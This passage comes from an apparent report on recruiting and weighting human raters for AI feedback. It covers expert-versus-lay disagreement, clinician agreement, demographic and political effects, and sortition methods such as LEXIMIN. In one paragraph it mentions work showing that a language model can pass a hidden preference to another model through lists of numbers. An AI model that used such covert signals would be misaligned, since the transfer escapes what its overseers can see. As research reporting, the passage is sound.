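Some combinations work. We can have reason to accept a jury's verdict both because juries tend to get the facts right and because their members were chosen at random. Extension and evidence can also be combined if the designers want raters to track an outside standard. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) describes something close to this. OpenAI wrote detailed guides to desired and undesired behavior, asked outside mental health experts to review its definitions and policies, and had clinicians rate the model's answers. Authority and extension can't be combined,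 because screening raters for agreement with the designers removes the independence that authority requires.

Coyne mainly advises breaking a word like "harmful" into separate questions and giving each its own panel. Clinicians can judge whether the dosing schedule is safe. The company can decide whether the tone should be friendly, since no fact settles that and the product is its own. Reasonable people may keep disagreeing about whether a chatbot should give dosing schedules at all. Coyne would leave such questions to the designers or the public, and favors the public when the stakes for society are high.

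Separate panels cost more, and someone still has to decide how much each one's verdict counts. Coyne acknowledges this and says the same three roles apply to that decision. People can also disagree about which panel should decide a question. Coyne would let the public decide whether a model should state who won the 2020 US election or refuse to answer, even though the winner is a matter of fact. A representative panel could then vote to withhold a true answer, which some readers will see as a reason not to give it such questions.

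### Replacing lay raters with experts

A developer who wants evidence about facts may want to replace its lay raters with experts. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) reanalyzed two public datasets to measure how much this change matters. The larger, MultiPref, contains 10,461 comparisons between answers from six language models. Two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each comparison.

The two experts disagreed on 50.1% of the comparisons. With only two people in each pool, a split leaves no majority, so the main analysis kept only the 2,885 comparisons on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers did too. The two pools still gave different labels on 23.6% of these. They picked opposite winners on 9.2%, and on the other 14.4% one pool picked a winner while the other called a tie.

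Jha treats 9.2% as a lower bound, because items on which both pools are unanimous are probably the easier ones. The figure depends heavily on how split pairs are counted. If every split counts as a tie, the same 265 or so reversals make up 2.5% of the full dataset. Under the tie-breaking rule that Jha used for the full ranking, the figure is 29.8%. Across the full dataset, the pools disagreed about as often when one model was clearly better overall as when the two were closely matched.

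The second dataset, MT-Bench, compares the judgments of the benchmark's designers with those of experts they recruited. On 246 items where each group was unanimous, the two groups gave different labels on 30.5% and picked opposite winners on 8.5%. If the designers had wanted raters to reproduce their own judgment, they would have had to mark the experts wrong on nearly a third of these items.

Part of the 23.6% must come from ordinary differences between any two pairs of people rather than from expertise. Two experts from the same pool split on half of all items, so a second pair of experts would surely have contradicted the first pair on some of the 2,885. Jha doesn't report that comparison, or what happens when the same four raters are regrouped into random pairs. The 23.6% therefore measures how much the label depends on which four people the researchers hired, and the share due to expertise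 is unknown.

### Why the ranking stayed the same

Despite these differences, both pools ranked the six models in the same order in both datasets, because reversals in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose experts prefer model X's answer to model Y's in 60 of 100 comparisons, and lay raters reverse five of X's wins and four of its losses. Nine labels change, but X's win rate falls by only one point, to 59%. In MultiPref, switching from experts to crowdworkers moved the six models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 points.

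A reward model trains on the individual comparisons, so all nine reversed labels reach it. If the reversals are random, training averages out much of their effect, and the main harm is a noisier signal. If they follow a pattern, the reward model can learn it. For example, if lay raters consistently favored answers like the friendly two-week schedule while clinicians marked them down, a model trained on lay labels would learn to produce more of them. Jha didn't train a reward model, so this harm is a conjecture, although the AI judges in the study did agree more often with the lay pool.

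The stable ranking is also less reassuring than it looks. Two neighboring models trade places if switching pools moves one relative to the other by more than the gap between them. In MultiPref, those relative movements had a standard deviation of 2.6 points. Jha assumed that they follow a bell curve and asked what would happen if more models were spaced evenly over the same range of win rates. The middle column below follows from the same assumptions:

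| Models ranked | Gap between neighbors | Chance that a given pair swaps | Chance that at least one model moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.0 points | 6% | 0.28 |
| 10 | 2.2 points | 20% | 0.86 |
| 20 | 1.1 points | 34% | 0.9997 |

Ten models form nine neighboring pairs. If each pair has an 80% chance of keeping its order, all nine keep it only about 14% of the time, which leaves the 0.86 chance that at least one pair switches.

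These probabilities are rough. Jha takes confidence from a separate check that resampled the real items, in which at least one model also moved 28% of the time. But the real models were not evenly spaced. Two of them were 0.8 points apart, and Jha gives that pair alone a 38% chance of swapping. Applying the same formula to the actual gaps gives a roughly 60% chance that at least one of the six models moves, so the match at 28% looks like a coincidence. The general point doesn't depend on that match, because more models in the same range means smaller gaps and more swaps.

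The rule for counting judgments can matter as much as the choice of raters. Jha tried five ways of handling split pairs, and one of them, a hypothetical rule that favored whichever answer came first, changed the results for four of the six models.

### How often professionals agree

Hiring a different expert would have changed a MultiPref label half the time. Those experts were screened raters. Some licensed professionals judging answers in their own field do better, but the results vary widely.

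Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, had three psychiatrists score 360 AI answers to invented mental health messages. The psychiatrists practiced with the scales together for 90 minutes, then worked alone, scoring each answer from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including correctness, empathy and clarity about the AI's limits. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that reflects differences between the answers. It ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 for the eight qualities, and researchers usually call anything below 0.40 poor. The psychiatrists disagreed more about suicide and self-harm than about attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), though the gap between suicide and ADHD was only about a seventh of a point.

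Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) found much better agreement on a similar task in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*. Six clinicians judged 90 simulated conversations between chatbots and users at different levels of suicide risk, with three clinicians rating each conversation. Their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.77, and all three gave the same rating 75% of the time. When they disagreed, the most common mismatch was one clinician choosing "best practice" and another "high potential for harm".

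The instructions probably explain some of the difference between the two studies. Bentley and colleagues' clinicians filled in a form with 30 specific items, trained together and got feedback after every 30 conversations. Clinicians using an earlier version of the benchmark, described in the *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025), agreed with one another only 36% to 48% of the time, depending on the question. *VERA-MH* (2026) attributes the improved agreement between clinicians and AI judges partly to narrower questions and a step-by-step structure.

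The clinicians may have agreed so closely because they shared a view of what is safe, or because the form left them little to decide. All six worked for Spring Health, the company behind the benchmark. In Coyne's terms, raters who follow a detailed rubric closely are partly extending the judgment of whoever wrote it. Their agreement shows that they can apply the rubric consistently, but the rubric needs a separate check.

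Lawyers fall somewhere in between. For *LEXam* (2025), a legal reasoning benchmark built from law exams, three legally trained experts scored 50 question-and-answer pairs from 0 to 10. Their scores had an average correlation of 0.70, but a weighted kappa, which also penalizes differences in the scores' level, was only 0.49. The experts may have ranked the answers similarly while some graded more strictly than others. A narrower task helped, as it did with the clinicians. In *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (2025), agreement on whether answers were correct improved by 11% when reviewers judged each answer point by point.

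Raw agreement percentages are hard to interpret without the approval rate. OpenAI reports that its clinicians agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether an answer was desirable. Agreement of 75% would give a kappa of 0.5 if each clinician approved half the answers, but only about 0.2 if each approved 80%. OpenAI doesn't publish the approval rate alongside the agreement figures, so we can't tell which kappa is closer.

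### Noise or schools of thought

Suppose two psychiatrists disagree about the antidepressant answer. One of them may have been tired or misread it, and using more raters per answer would average out such errors. They may have imagined different patients, which a fuller prompt would make less likely. Or they may have a lasting disagreement about what good care is. Which psychiatrists sit on the panel matters only for this last kind of disagreement.

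Jafari and colleagues argue for the third explanation. They interviewed the psychiatrists after the rating and found three approaches. Rater A looked first at whether an answer could hurt someone, Rater B at whether it would keep a person engaged and seeking help, and Rater C at whether it allowed for users' varied cultures and circumstances. When scoring clarity about the AI's limits, C wanted an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional, and gave 92% of the answers a 2. A was satisfied if an answer didn't pose as therapy and suggested professional help. C gave a 2 to 96% of the answers that A gave a 4, which is far too regular to be the result of carelessness.

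The rest of Jafari and colleagues' case is weaker. They describe C as consistently demanding, partly because C gave the highest scores for severity and likelihood of harm, which they take to mean that C saw the most danger. But on their printed scale, a 5 means no foreseeable harm. If C followed the scale, C considered the answers safer than the other two raters did, while marking them lowest on empathy and on clarity about limits. The study also had only one psychiatrist for each approach, so it can't separate the effect of a school of thought from one person's habits.

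*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) provides the best evidence on the other side. It covers 60,896 judgments from HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical answers, in which 186 physicians marked whether an answer met a written criterion. Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. The physician's identity accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in judgments, which suggests that little of the disagreement arose because some physicians were stricter than others. The criterion accounted for 15.8%, and the remaining 81.8% was specific to the case or random.

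Missing information seems to be one cause of the disagreement. Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the user's message was ambiguous or lacked context that the user could have supplied, compared with 13.4% where the medicine itself was uncertain and 13.2% where nothing was uncertain. The antidepressant question doesn't say which drug the user takes or for how long, so each physician has to assume those details. As Rater B told Jafari and colleagues, "I might imagine a different person than you do." But these categories explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

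The 2.4% captures only a physician's overall strictness, so schools of thought could still exist. A physician who is strict about disclaimers and relaxed about tone could look average. When Borgohain and Mariathas allowed for physicians who are strict on some criteria and lenient on others, this pattern accounted for about half of the 15.8% previously attributed to the criterion, or roughly 8% of all variation. Schools of thought would naturally show up in this share, which is modest. More could be hidden in the remaining 81.8%, since no physician judged the same case twice and the analysis can't separate stable reactions from chance.

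### What a mix of specialties would do

None of these studies had enough people from different specialties judge the same AI answers to show whether specialty affects grading. Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians disagreed no less on cases in their own specialty, but they had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases that person received, and they concede that the test was weak. They also found no reliable difference between any two specialties in how much disagreement their questions produced. That result compares question topics, so it can't show whether, for example, psychiatrists grade differently from family doctors.

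Each panel in Bentley and colleagues' study had one psychologist and two counselors or therapists. If the professions had held distinct views, the other two should often have outvoted the psychologist. But the psychologist was the dissenter in only 7 of the 113 two-to-one splits, compared with about 38 expected by chance. In the other 106, a counselor or therapist disagreed with the other two members. The study had only two psychologists, and panel members had a detailed form to follow, so this shows only that a mix of professions need not divide a panel along professional lines.

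Older research on medical guidelines points the same way. In *An experimental study of determinants of the extent of disagreement*, Hutchings, Raine and colleagues (2005) had 16 groups rate mental health treatments. Some groups had only general practitioners, while others also included mental health professionals. The mix made no significant difference to how much the members of a group disagreed, but groups with the same level of disagreement can still reach different verdicts.

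On narrow clinical questions, a developer will probably gain more from clearer instructions, fuller prompts and extra raters than from balancing specialties. The choice of raters can matter more when the question is what an AI should be allowed to do. If a three-person panel decides by majority, and an answer needs at least a 3 for clarity about the AI's limits, two raters who score like A would pass every answer in Jafari and colleagues' set, since A gave only 3s, 4s and 5s. Two who score like C would fail at least 92% of them. If the raters work alone, this difference comes entirely from whose scores are counted, whereas specialist judges also influence their colleagues.

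Adding psychiatrists from more schools would not settle that dispute, because whether a chatbot must announce that it is an AI isn't a clinical question. By Coyne's test, the designers or a representative panel of the public should decide it, and the psychiatrists' scores are a small poll of one profession. Clinicians are still the right people to judge whether the two-week schedule is dangerous. Jafari and colleagues recommend asking experts to state their approach before they rate and keeping their scores separate. A developer could then see whether experts who disagree about the schedule differ over the medicine or over the proper role of a chatbot, and send questions about the chatbot's role to a different panel.

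## Measuring whether raters' politics and backgrounds change their judgments

A developer that wants the public's view on whether chatbots should give out dosing schedules has to decide what counts as a fair cross-section of the public. Raters differ in politics, gender, age, ethnicity, religion, education and country, and nobody can balance a panel on all of them. Five attributes with just two values each make 32 combinations. Every quota also slows recruitment and raises its cost, so the developer should find out which attributes change judgments on its own task before setting quotas.

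### A pilot in which everyone rates the same answers

Researchers can test whether raters' backgrounds change their judgments by running a pilot in which many people of known background rate the same answers, and rate some of the answers twice. In the invented example below, two raters from group A and two from group B each score two chatbot answers for harm, from 0 to 10, and score them again a week later.

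| Rater | Answer about a hotel refund | Answer about immigration |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 4, then 2 | 8, then 10 |
| A2 | 0, then 2 | 8, then 6 |
| B1 | 2, then 4 | 6, then 4 |
| B2 | 2, then 0 | 2, then 4 |

The scores average 4. To see where the variation comes from, we measure how far each source in turn moves scores from where they would otherwise be, and square that distance. Squaring is convenient because the squared distances add up to the total variation, which is 8 here.

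| Source | What the scores show | Squared distance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item | The answers average 2 and 6, each 2 points from 4 | 4 | 50% |
| Group, overall | A's average 5 and B's average 3, each 1 point from 4 | 1 | 12.5% |
| Group, on particular items | The groups are level on the refund and 4 points apart on immigration, so each is 1 point off the usual 2-point gap | 1 | 12.5% |
| Individual | Each rater averages 1 point above or below their group | 1 | 12.5% |
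| Noise | Each score is 1 point from that rater's own average for that answer | 1 | 12.5% |

Suppose the developer flags any answer with an average score of 5 or more. A panel of A's would give the immigration answer an 8 and flag it, while a panel of B's would give it a 4 and pass it. Both panels would give the refund answer a 2 and pass it. The choice of group therefore changes only the immigration answer's label, even though group differences make up only a quarter of the variation.

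Real pilots have uneven numbers of raters and ratings, so researchers use a multilevel model, which treats each rating as a sum:

rating = overall average + item effect + group effect + individual effect + remainder

They often summarize the group effect by how much the variance between raters shrinks once the model includes group membership. The four raters above have average scores of 6, 4, 4 and 2, a variance of 2. The variance around each group's own average is 1, so group membership accounts for half of the variance between raters. In real safety datasets, the share is closer to a twentieth. This summary misses gaps between groups that appear only on particular answers.

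Everyone in the pilot should rate the same answers, or a random selection of them. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, reanalyzed four datasets of harmful-language ratings. In one, Hindu raters seemed to react differently to comments full of slang and misspellings, but this was due to which comments each rater happened to receive. Repeat ratings are also needed to tell a rater's lasting quirks from noise. Borgohain and Mariathas's study of physicians had none, so it could not separate the two.

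Recruiting groups of about equal size also helps, even if the final panel will mirror the population, because a proportional sample includes too few people from small groups. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025) analyzes ratings of AI-generated images by a pool of raters with nearly equal numbers in every combination of two genders, five ethnicities and three age groups.

The precision of a group comparison depends more on the number of people than on the number of ratings. In POPQUORN, a dataset of Reddit comments, 262 people gave 13,036 offensiveness ratings. Earlier researchers had found differences by background, but when Maurer and colleagues allowed for each rater's personal habits, no background trait had a reliable effect by itself. If about half of each group would flag a single answer, comparing 50 people with 50 others gives a standard error of 10 percentage points,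 so even a 20-point gap could just about be due to chance. A pilot needs roughly 390 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point gap. Pooling many answers of the same kind reduces that number, provided the groups differ in the same direction on all of them.

### What politics changes

Raters' average scores across all posts may not show whether their politics affect their judgments. According to Maurer and colleagues, Sap and colleagues found in *Annotators with Attitudes* (2022) that more conservative raters scored anti-Black statements as less toxic than other raters did, and posts in African American English as more toxic. In a mixed set of posts, these differences would partly cancel, so conservatives could look no stricter or more lenient than anyone else.

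*How Crowd Worker Factors Influence* (Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James and colleagues, 2023) reported similar results from 109 crowd workers who labeled sexist and misogynistic posts. The workers' political inclination affected both their accuracy and how readily they called a post hate speech, as did their personality, moral integrity and sexist attitudes.

*When Conservatives See Red but Liberals Feel Blue* (2025), an article in *The Journal of Politics*, extends the finding to the ordinary labeling work of political scientists. In two cases, one with images from the United States and one with text from the Netherlands, labelers of different gender and political identity gave significantly different labels on a range of tasks. These differences are unlikely to be due to chance, but with enough labels, even a gap too small to alter any result can be statistically significant, so a developer still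 needs to know its size.

In an experiment reported in *Whose truth is it anyway?*, van der Velden, Loecherbach and colleagues (2025) asked 2,000 people in the Netherlands and 2,000 in the United States what position a party had taken in a short sentence. Some sentences were clear, such as one in which the Democrats call for a wealth tax on the richest Americans. Others were vague, such as one in which the Democrats only want the tax system to work differently. Overall, people far from a party politically read its position about as accurately as people close to it. On vague sentences, political distance changed the chance of a correct reading by about 10 percentage points in the Netherlands and 5 in the United States, but in opposite directions and under different definitions of "correct".

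Replacing the party's name with an X had a larger effect, raising accuracy on vague sentences by about 15 points in an unplanned analysis by van der Velden and colleagues. For this kind of task, a developer would do better to rewrite vague items and hide party names than to balance the panel by party. But this task has a right answer, and politics may well matter more when raters judge what is offensive or what a chatbot should be allowed to do.

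On the platform X, users write and rate Community Notes, which add context to misleading posts. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) compares notes written by language models with notes written by people, and sorts raters into left, neutral and right using a score inferred from how they rate. All three groups favored the AI notes, neutral raters by the most and those on the right by the least. On average, a panel drawn from any one group would have preferred the AI notes, but the size of that preference would have depended on the group.

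A preference that looks political can also have another cause. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, searched seven datasets of raters' choices for the features that make an answer win or lose. In one of them, Community Alignment, answers that stressed sustainability won 34 points less often. Conservatives did not dominate the pool, since 75% of the raters described themselves as center or left-leaning. The examples suggested that raters were marking down irrelevant material, because the prompts had nothing to do with the environment. Balancing that pool by party would not have helped. Movva and colleagues did find other preferences that varied with raters' country, gender and politics.

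### Chatbot safety by age, gender, ethnicity and country

One of the best sources on demographics is DICES, a collection of safety ratings of chatbot conversations. *DICES Dataset* (2023) presents it as a way to study how views of safety vary, with many ratings per conversation and detailed information about each rater. In one part, 104 people all judged the same 350 conversations. In a larger part, 119 people in the United States and India gave about 51,000 ratings of 990 conversations, or roughly 52 per conversation. Liu and colleagues later used DICES for their experiment on assigning raters.

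Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, fitted multilevel models to the larger part of DICES and to seven other safety datasets. They tested demographics (age, gender and, where available, ethnicity) and also cultural zone, a grouping of countries by their answers to the World Values Survey. In DICES, demographics accounted for 7.4% of the differences in raters' overall strictness. More than nine-tenths of those differences therefore lay between people of the same age group, gender and ethnicity. The average over all eight datasets was 5.25% for demographics and 5.08% for cultural zone, but the balance between them varied a great deal:

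| What raters judged | Share due to demographics | Share due to cultural zone |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot conversations (DICES) | 7.4% | 7.6% |
| Safety of AI-generated images (DIVE) | 8.9% | 2.6% |
| Stereotypes in AI-generated images (CulturalFrames) | 4.4% | 18.4% |
| Offensive comments (D3) | 0.8% | 5.2% |
| Hateful posts (CREHate) | 5.6% | 0.4% |

Part of this comes from the data. For example, D3 and CulturalFrames didn't record ethnicity, which may be why demographics had so little effect there. But the last two rows cover similar material and show nearly opposite results, so a developer can't safely take its list of attributes from another study.

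These shares are small and measure only overall strictness, so Saakyan and colleagues also looked at single items. They divided countries into four quadrants by whether their values are more traditional or secular and whether they emphasize survival or self-expression. Then they counted the items that a majority in exactly one quadrant would probably call unsafe. In DICES, this was true of 130 of the 990 conversations (13.1%). Of these, 107 were unsafe only to the quadrant that includes India, and 23 only to the quadrant that includes the United States. The rate was around 10% in most of the other datasets. The writer of one comment in D3 demanded to know how many more decades the Roman Catholic Church would need to "wise up". All 5 raters from traditional, self-expressive countries flagged it, but none of the 8 from secular, self-expressive countries did.

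The 10% figure is rough because a quadrant needed only three votes to count, and two flags out of three could be enough to mark it as the one that objected. If every rater had the same 40% chance of flagging an item, a majority in a group of three would still vote "unsafe" 35% of the time. With a stricter cutoff, the 10% fell to about 3%. In DICES, all the raters in the quadrant with India belonged to one ethnic group, so the data can't separate culture from ethnicity or from other differences between crowd workers in the two countries. Even so, 3% of a large dataset is a lot of answers, and an average over all answers would hide them.

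Testing each attribute separately can also miss the effects of combinations. *Who and What?* covers a dataset of hate speech ratings in which neither age nor ideology had a reliable effect alone, but the combination did. Older conservatives gave lower scores than younger conservatives, while older liberals gave higher scores than younger liberals. In DIVE, *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) measures how much more a group's members agree with one another than with outsiders, with 1 meaning that they agree equally with both. Gen Z raters as a whole scored 1.03, but the score was 1.38 for Black Gen Z raters, 1.19 for White ones and 1.12 for Latinx ones.

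Studying combinations of demographic traits requires many ratings. DIVE has about 32 ratings per image, or about one for each of the 30 combinations of two genders, five ethnicities and three age groups. That is too few to draw conclusions about a particular image. Testing more combinations also makes it more likely that one will stand out by chance.

### Why a group label says little about one rater

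In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) argue against relying on group labels. They trained Llama 3, an open-weight language model, to predict the exact score an individual rater gave a text. The data came from 2,614 raters on five tasks: intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, sentiment and the safety of the 350 DICES conversations.

When the model had already seen other ratings by the same person, adding that person's age, gender, race and education improved its predictions. An ID number alone improved them much more. For raters the model had never seen, demographics gave no improvement over the text alone. Most of the earlier gain came from raters whose unusual combination of attributes made them identifiable as individuals. The test did not include politics.

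Maurer and colleagues reach a similar view using a different approach. In their four datasets, background traits by themselves rarely had a reliable effect, while attitudes more often did. In D3, raters who cared most about protecting vulnerable people rated differently from others, and this difference appeared in both halves when the researchers split the raters at random. Only about half of all the effects they detected appeared in both halves, so a single pilot is a weak basis for setting quotas. In another dataset, the best predictor was whether the rater thought the comment should be removed, but this is nearly the same judgment as the rating itself, and a developer can't use it to recruit raters.

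The reply is that a panel is not one person. Suppose that group A's members each have a 55% chance of flagging an answer, and group B's members a 45% chance. Someone who guesses a rater's vote from the group will be right 55% of the time, which is barely better than a coin toss. But consider what happens to the majority label as the panel grows:

| Raters on the panel | All A: chance of a flag | All B: chance of a flag |
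|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 45% |
| 5 | 59% | 41% |
| 101 | 84% | 16% |

In a large panel, individual differences average out, but the difference between the groups remains. This also helps explain how groups can differ on average while a model like the one Orlikowski and colleagues trained predicts no better when given each rater's group. If a model predicts a person's most likely score, group information helps only when it changes which score is most likely, and a small shift in the average seldom does that.

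So *Beyond Demographics* is good evidence against predicting how a particular 60-year-old woman will judge an answer, or asking a language model to judge it as she would, but much weaker evidence that the number of 60-year-old women on the panel doesn't matter. In the example, however, the mix affects the majority label because the two groups' rates lie on either side of 50%. If the rates were 85% and 75%, a large panel of either group would flag the answer almost every time, and the mix would not affect the label. When a developer uses the average rather than the majority, the effect is the gap between the groups multiplied by the change in one group's share. With a 10-point gap, going from a panel that is 50% A to one that is 70% A raises the share of flags by only 2 points.

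### Disagreement that does not last

Some apparent differences between raters would disappear if the same people answered again. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that, on several issues, people's answers to the same question at different times were barely related. Many had no opinion but answered anyway. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that AI developers face the same problem, especially on value-laden questions. When they removed the most inconsistent raters, 18.6% of majority harm labels flipped and average ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale.

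Some of the 18.6% may come from the smaller panel size rather than bad measurement, because smaller panels are less stable and removing raters at random would also flip some labels. But Ghafouri and colleagues report that the inconsistency shifts ratings in a particular direction, which random removal would not do on average.

Inconsistent raters can produce a gap between groups whose opinions don't differ. Suppose every careful rater in both groups scores an answer 20 out of 100, and every careless one clicks the middle of the scale, at 50. If 30% of group A and 10% of group B are careless, A averages 29 and B averages 23. Anyone using a quota to balance the two groups would be treating that 6-point gap as a difference in values. When carelessness is equally common in both groups, it makes real gaps look smaller instead.

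A pilot can check for inconsistent raters by showing some answers twice, changing the wording of the question, and randomizing the order of the answers. The developer should then compare the groups both with and without the inconsistent raters. It should also check what share of each group is removed, since dropping a fifth of one group and a twentieth of another changes the panel's make-up.

Consistency checks can miss differences in how raters interpret a criterion. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive, and both may apply their reading consistently. Asking a few raters from each group to explain their scores is the easiest way to find such differences.

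### What carries over from neutral content

When raters judge political content, their politics can carry over into models trained on their labels. For *Hope vs. Hate* (2025), researchers collected labels for comments on LGBTQ+ news and trained separate models on the labels from Republicans, Democrats and independents. The models agreed with one another more than the raters had, but party differences remained.

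It is less clear whether a model picks up raters' views when the content is neutral. If raters in one country choose between two answers about booking a hotel, the model might pick up their views on religion or taxes. This is conceivable because work that Anthropic published in 2025 showed that a language model trained to like owls can pass that preference to another model through lists of numbers. But the hidden signal in that work came from a model, and human choices may not carry a comparable one.

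There is little direct evidence, and most of it is negative. In a small exploratory test, researchers trained four copies of a very small language model on everyday conversations, each with about 600 comparisons from raters in one country (the United States, Britain, Chile or Mexico). The American and British versions differed slightly in style, such as how often they used colons and question marks. On survey questions about unrelated topics, none of the four reliably leaned toward the opinions of its raters' country. With so little data and such a small model, the test could easily have missed a weak effect.

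There is also reason to expect the trace to be mainly one of style. Movva and colleagues explain that a comparison can reveal a preference only about something that differs between the two answers. If neither hotel answer has any political content, a rater's politics can affect the choice only through tastes that happen to correlate with them. In Community Alignment, raters were most divided over formatting. Most preferred bullet points, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. For neutral content, then, a developer has more reason to check whether raters differ in their tastes for length and layout than to recruit equal numbers from each party.

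### Which attributes deserve a quota

A panel should have a quota for an attribute if two conditions are met. Changing the mix of members on that attribute must change the panel's results by more than chance would, on the kind of answers the panel will judge. There must also be a reason, given the panel's purpose, to count that difference. A developer can check this in five steps.

1. Write down the candidate attributes before the pilot, each with a reason connected to the content. Politics is an obvious candidate for answers about immigration, and a weak one for answers about refunds. Saakyan and colleagues recommend adding cultural background to age, gender and ethnicity for safety ratings, with country of longest residence or birth as a stand-in.
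2. Build panels of different mixes from the pilot's ratings and count how many labels change. Then shuffle the group labels among the raters and count again. If all-A and all-B panels disagree on 14% of answers and shuffled groups disagree on 12%, a quota would achieve little. If the figures are 25% and 12%, the attribute matters.
3. See whether the gap survives in a fresh half of the raters, without the inconsistent ones, and with other attributes in the model. If party and religion overlap and only party keeps its effect, religion doesn't need its own quota.
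4. Try to remove the gap by clarifying the question or supplying missing context. Set a quota only for what is left.
5. Ask what the panel is for. A quota makes most sense when the panel is meant to report a community's views or decide on its behalf. When raters apply company policy or judge a fact, a gap between groups is something to correct, and a quota would only average the error.

The second step applies only partly to a panel that decides for the public, because people may reasonably refuse to accept rulings from a panel that leaves them out, even if the pilot shows that including them would change few labels. For any panel, recording the attributes that fail the test is useful, because groups that answer alike this year may differ when the topics change.

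## Reaching a target mix with quotas, lotteries and weights

Suppose a developer's pilot shows that political party and education both affect how its raters label outputs, and the developer wants a panel that matches the public on both. The people who sign up to rate AI outputs rarely match the public. The developer can choose a balanced subset of them, keep everyone but give some ratings more weight, or leave the ratings unweighted and change how it counts them.

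### Quotas on single attributes

Most of the theory comes from work on citizens' assemblies, which are panels of ordinary people who advise on a policy question such as abortion or climate change. Organizers invite thousands of people at random, and those who accept form the pool. As Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021) explain in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies*, the pool tends to have too many people from groups that are more likely to accept, such as college graduates. Organizers correct for this with quotas, which set a minimum and maximum number of seats for people with a given trait, such as 19 to 21 women on a 40-person panel.

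A panel can meet every quota and still lack whole combinations of traits. Suppose a 20-person panel needs 10 Democrats and 10 Republicans, and also 10 graduates and 10 non-graduates. Both of these panels qualify:

| | Democratic graduates | Democratic non-graduates | Republican graduates | Republican non-graduates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Panel 2 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Panel 2 has no Republican graduates, so any gap between its Democrats and Republicans could equally be due to education. A missing combination matters if people with both traits judge differently than either trait alone would predict. In the hate speech ratings that Maurer and colleagues reanalyzed, age and ideology mattered only in combination. A panel could meet separate quotas for age and ideology even if all its older members were liberals, and its ratings then couldn't show this effect.

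With two traits, the developer can set a quota for each of the four combinations. De Azevedo and Gölz (2026), in *Maximally Random Sortition*, explain that this doesn't work when there are many traits, because there are too many combinations and often nobody knows how common the complex ones are in the population. A reasonable compromise is to set quotas on single traits and add a few for combinations that made a difference in the pilot.

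Quotas also can't correct for who volunteers within each group. If the only non-graduates in the pool already love chatbots, the developer can seat the right number of them and still not learn what other non-graduates think.

### Lotteries and the LEXIMIN rule

Many different panels usually satisfy the same quotas, and sortition chooses among them by lottery. But some lotteries give people with unusual combinations of traits almost no chance of a seat, so Flanigan and colleagues designed a rule called LEXIMIN to prevent this. LEXIMIN assigns a probability to each valid panel so that the pool member least likely to be selected has as high a chance as possible. It then raises the second-lowest chance as far as it can, and so on. It draws one panel using those probabilities.

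For example, a pool of ten people might contain six female graduates, two male non-graduates, one female non-graduate and one male graduate. A two-person panel must have one woman and one man, and one graduate and one non-graduate. Of the 13 valid panels, 12 pair a female graduate with a male non-graduate, and one pairs the female non-graduate with the male graduate.

| Pool member | Chance if all 13 panels are equally likely | Chance under LEXIMIN |
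|---|---|---|
| Each female graduate | 15.4% | 14.3% |
| Each male non-graduate | 46.2% | 42.9% |
| The female non-graduate | 7.7% | 14.3% |
| The male graduate | 7.7% | 14.3% |

LEXIMIN picks the thirteenth panel one time in seven instead of one in 13. It can't pick that panel more often without pushing the female graduates' chance of selection below 14.3%. The male non-graduates still have a high chance because the quotas require them so often.

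Flanigan and colleagues compared LEXIMIN with an older method on data from ten real assemblies. In nine of them, the older method gave at least one volunteer almost no chance of being selected. The largest pool had 1,727 people for 110 seats, so equal chances would have been 6.4% each. The least likely volunteer had at most a 0.03% chance under the older method and 2.6% under LEXIMIN. An earlier paper, *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (2020), explains that a method that disfavors certain combinations of traits can exclude everyone who has them.

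Under LEXIMIN, someone who guesses which traits are scarce can falsely claim them and raise their chance of selection to as much as 100%, according to *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (Baharav and Flanigan, 2024). This matters more for paid raters than for assembly volunteers, because a rater who wants the work has a financial reason to lie. The opposite rule, which lowers the highest chances first, often leaves many people with no chance of selection. A developer that uses LEXIMIN should therefore collect people's traits before announcing the quotas and check them against earlier answers.

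The usual software for LEXIMIN also draws from only a small set of panels. De Azevedo and Gölz tested how this affects traits without quotas. Using data from real assemblies, they removed the quotas for one attribute, such as age, and calculated how often each method would still meet them. For some attributes, the usual LEXIMIN software would never have met the removed quotas. De Azevedo and Gölz propose giving every valid panel the same chance, as in the middle column of the table. This produces panels with more distinct combinations of traits and is harder to manipulate, but it is less fair to the volunteers least likely to be selected, whose chance averaged 3.4% compared with 8.0% under LEXIMIN. A slower version gives each volunteer the same chance as LEXIMIN does and keeps nearly all the added variety, but it finished in time for only about half of their 86 assemblies.

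A lottery is most useful when the panel is supposed to decide on the public's behalf, because it leaves the developer less room to handpick members. When a developer only needs a balanced set of paid raters, hiring more people from the scarce groups is usually simpler.

### Weights instead of a draw

Weighting keeps every rater and changes how much each one counts. Suppose a pool of 100 has 70 type A raters and 30 type B raters, and the developer wants the result to reflect an even split. Each rater's weight is their group's target share divided by its actual share:

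- Type A: 0.50 / 0.70 ≈ 0.71
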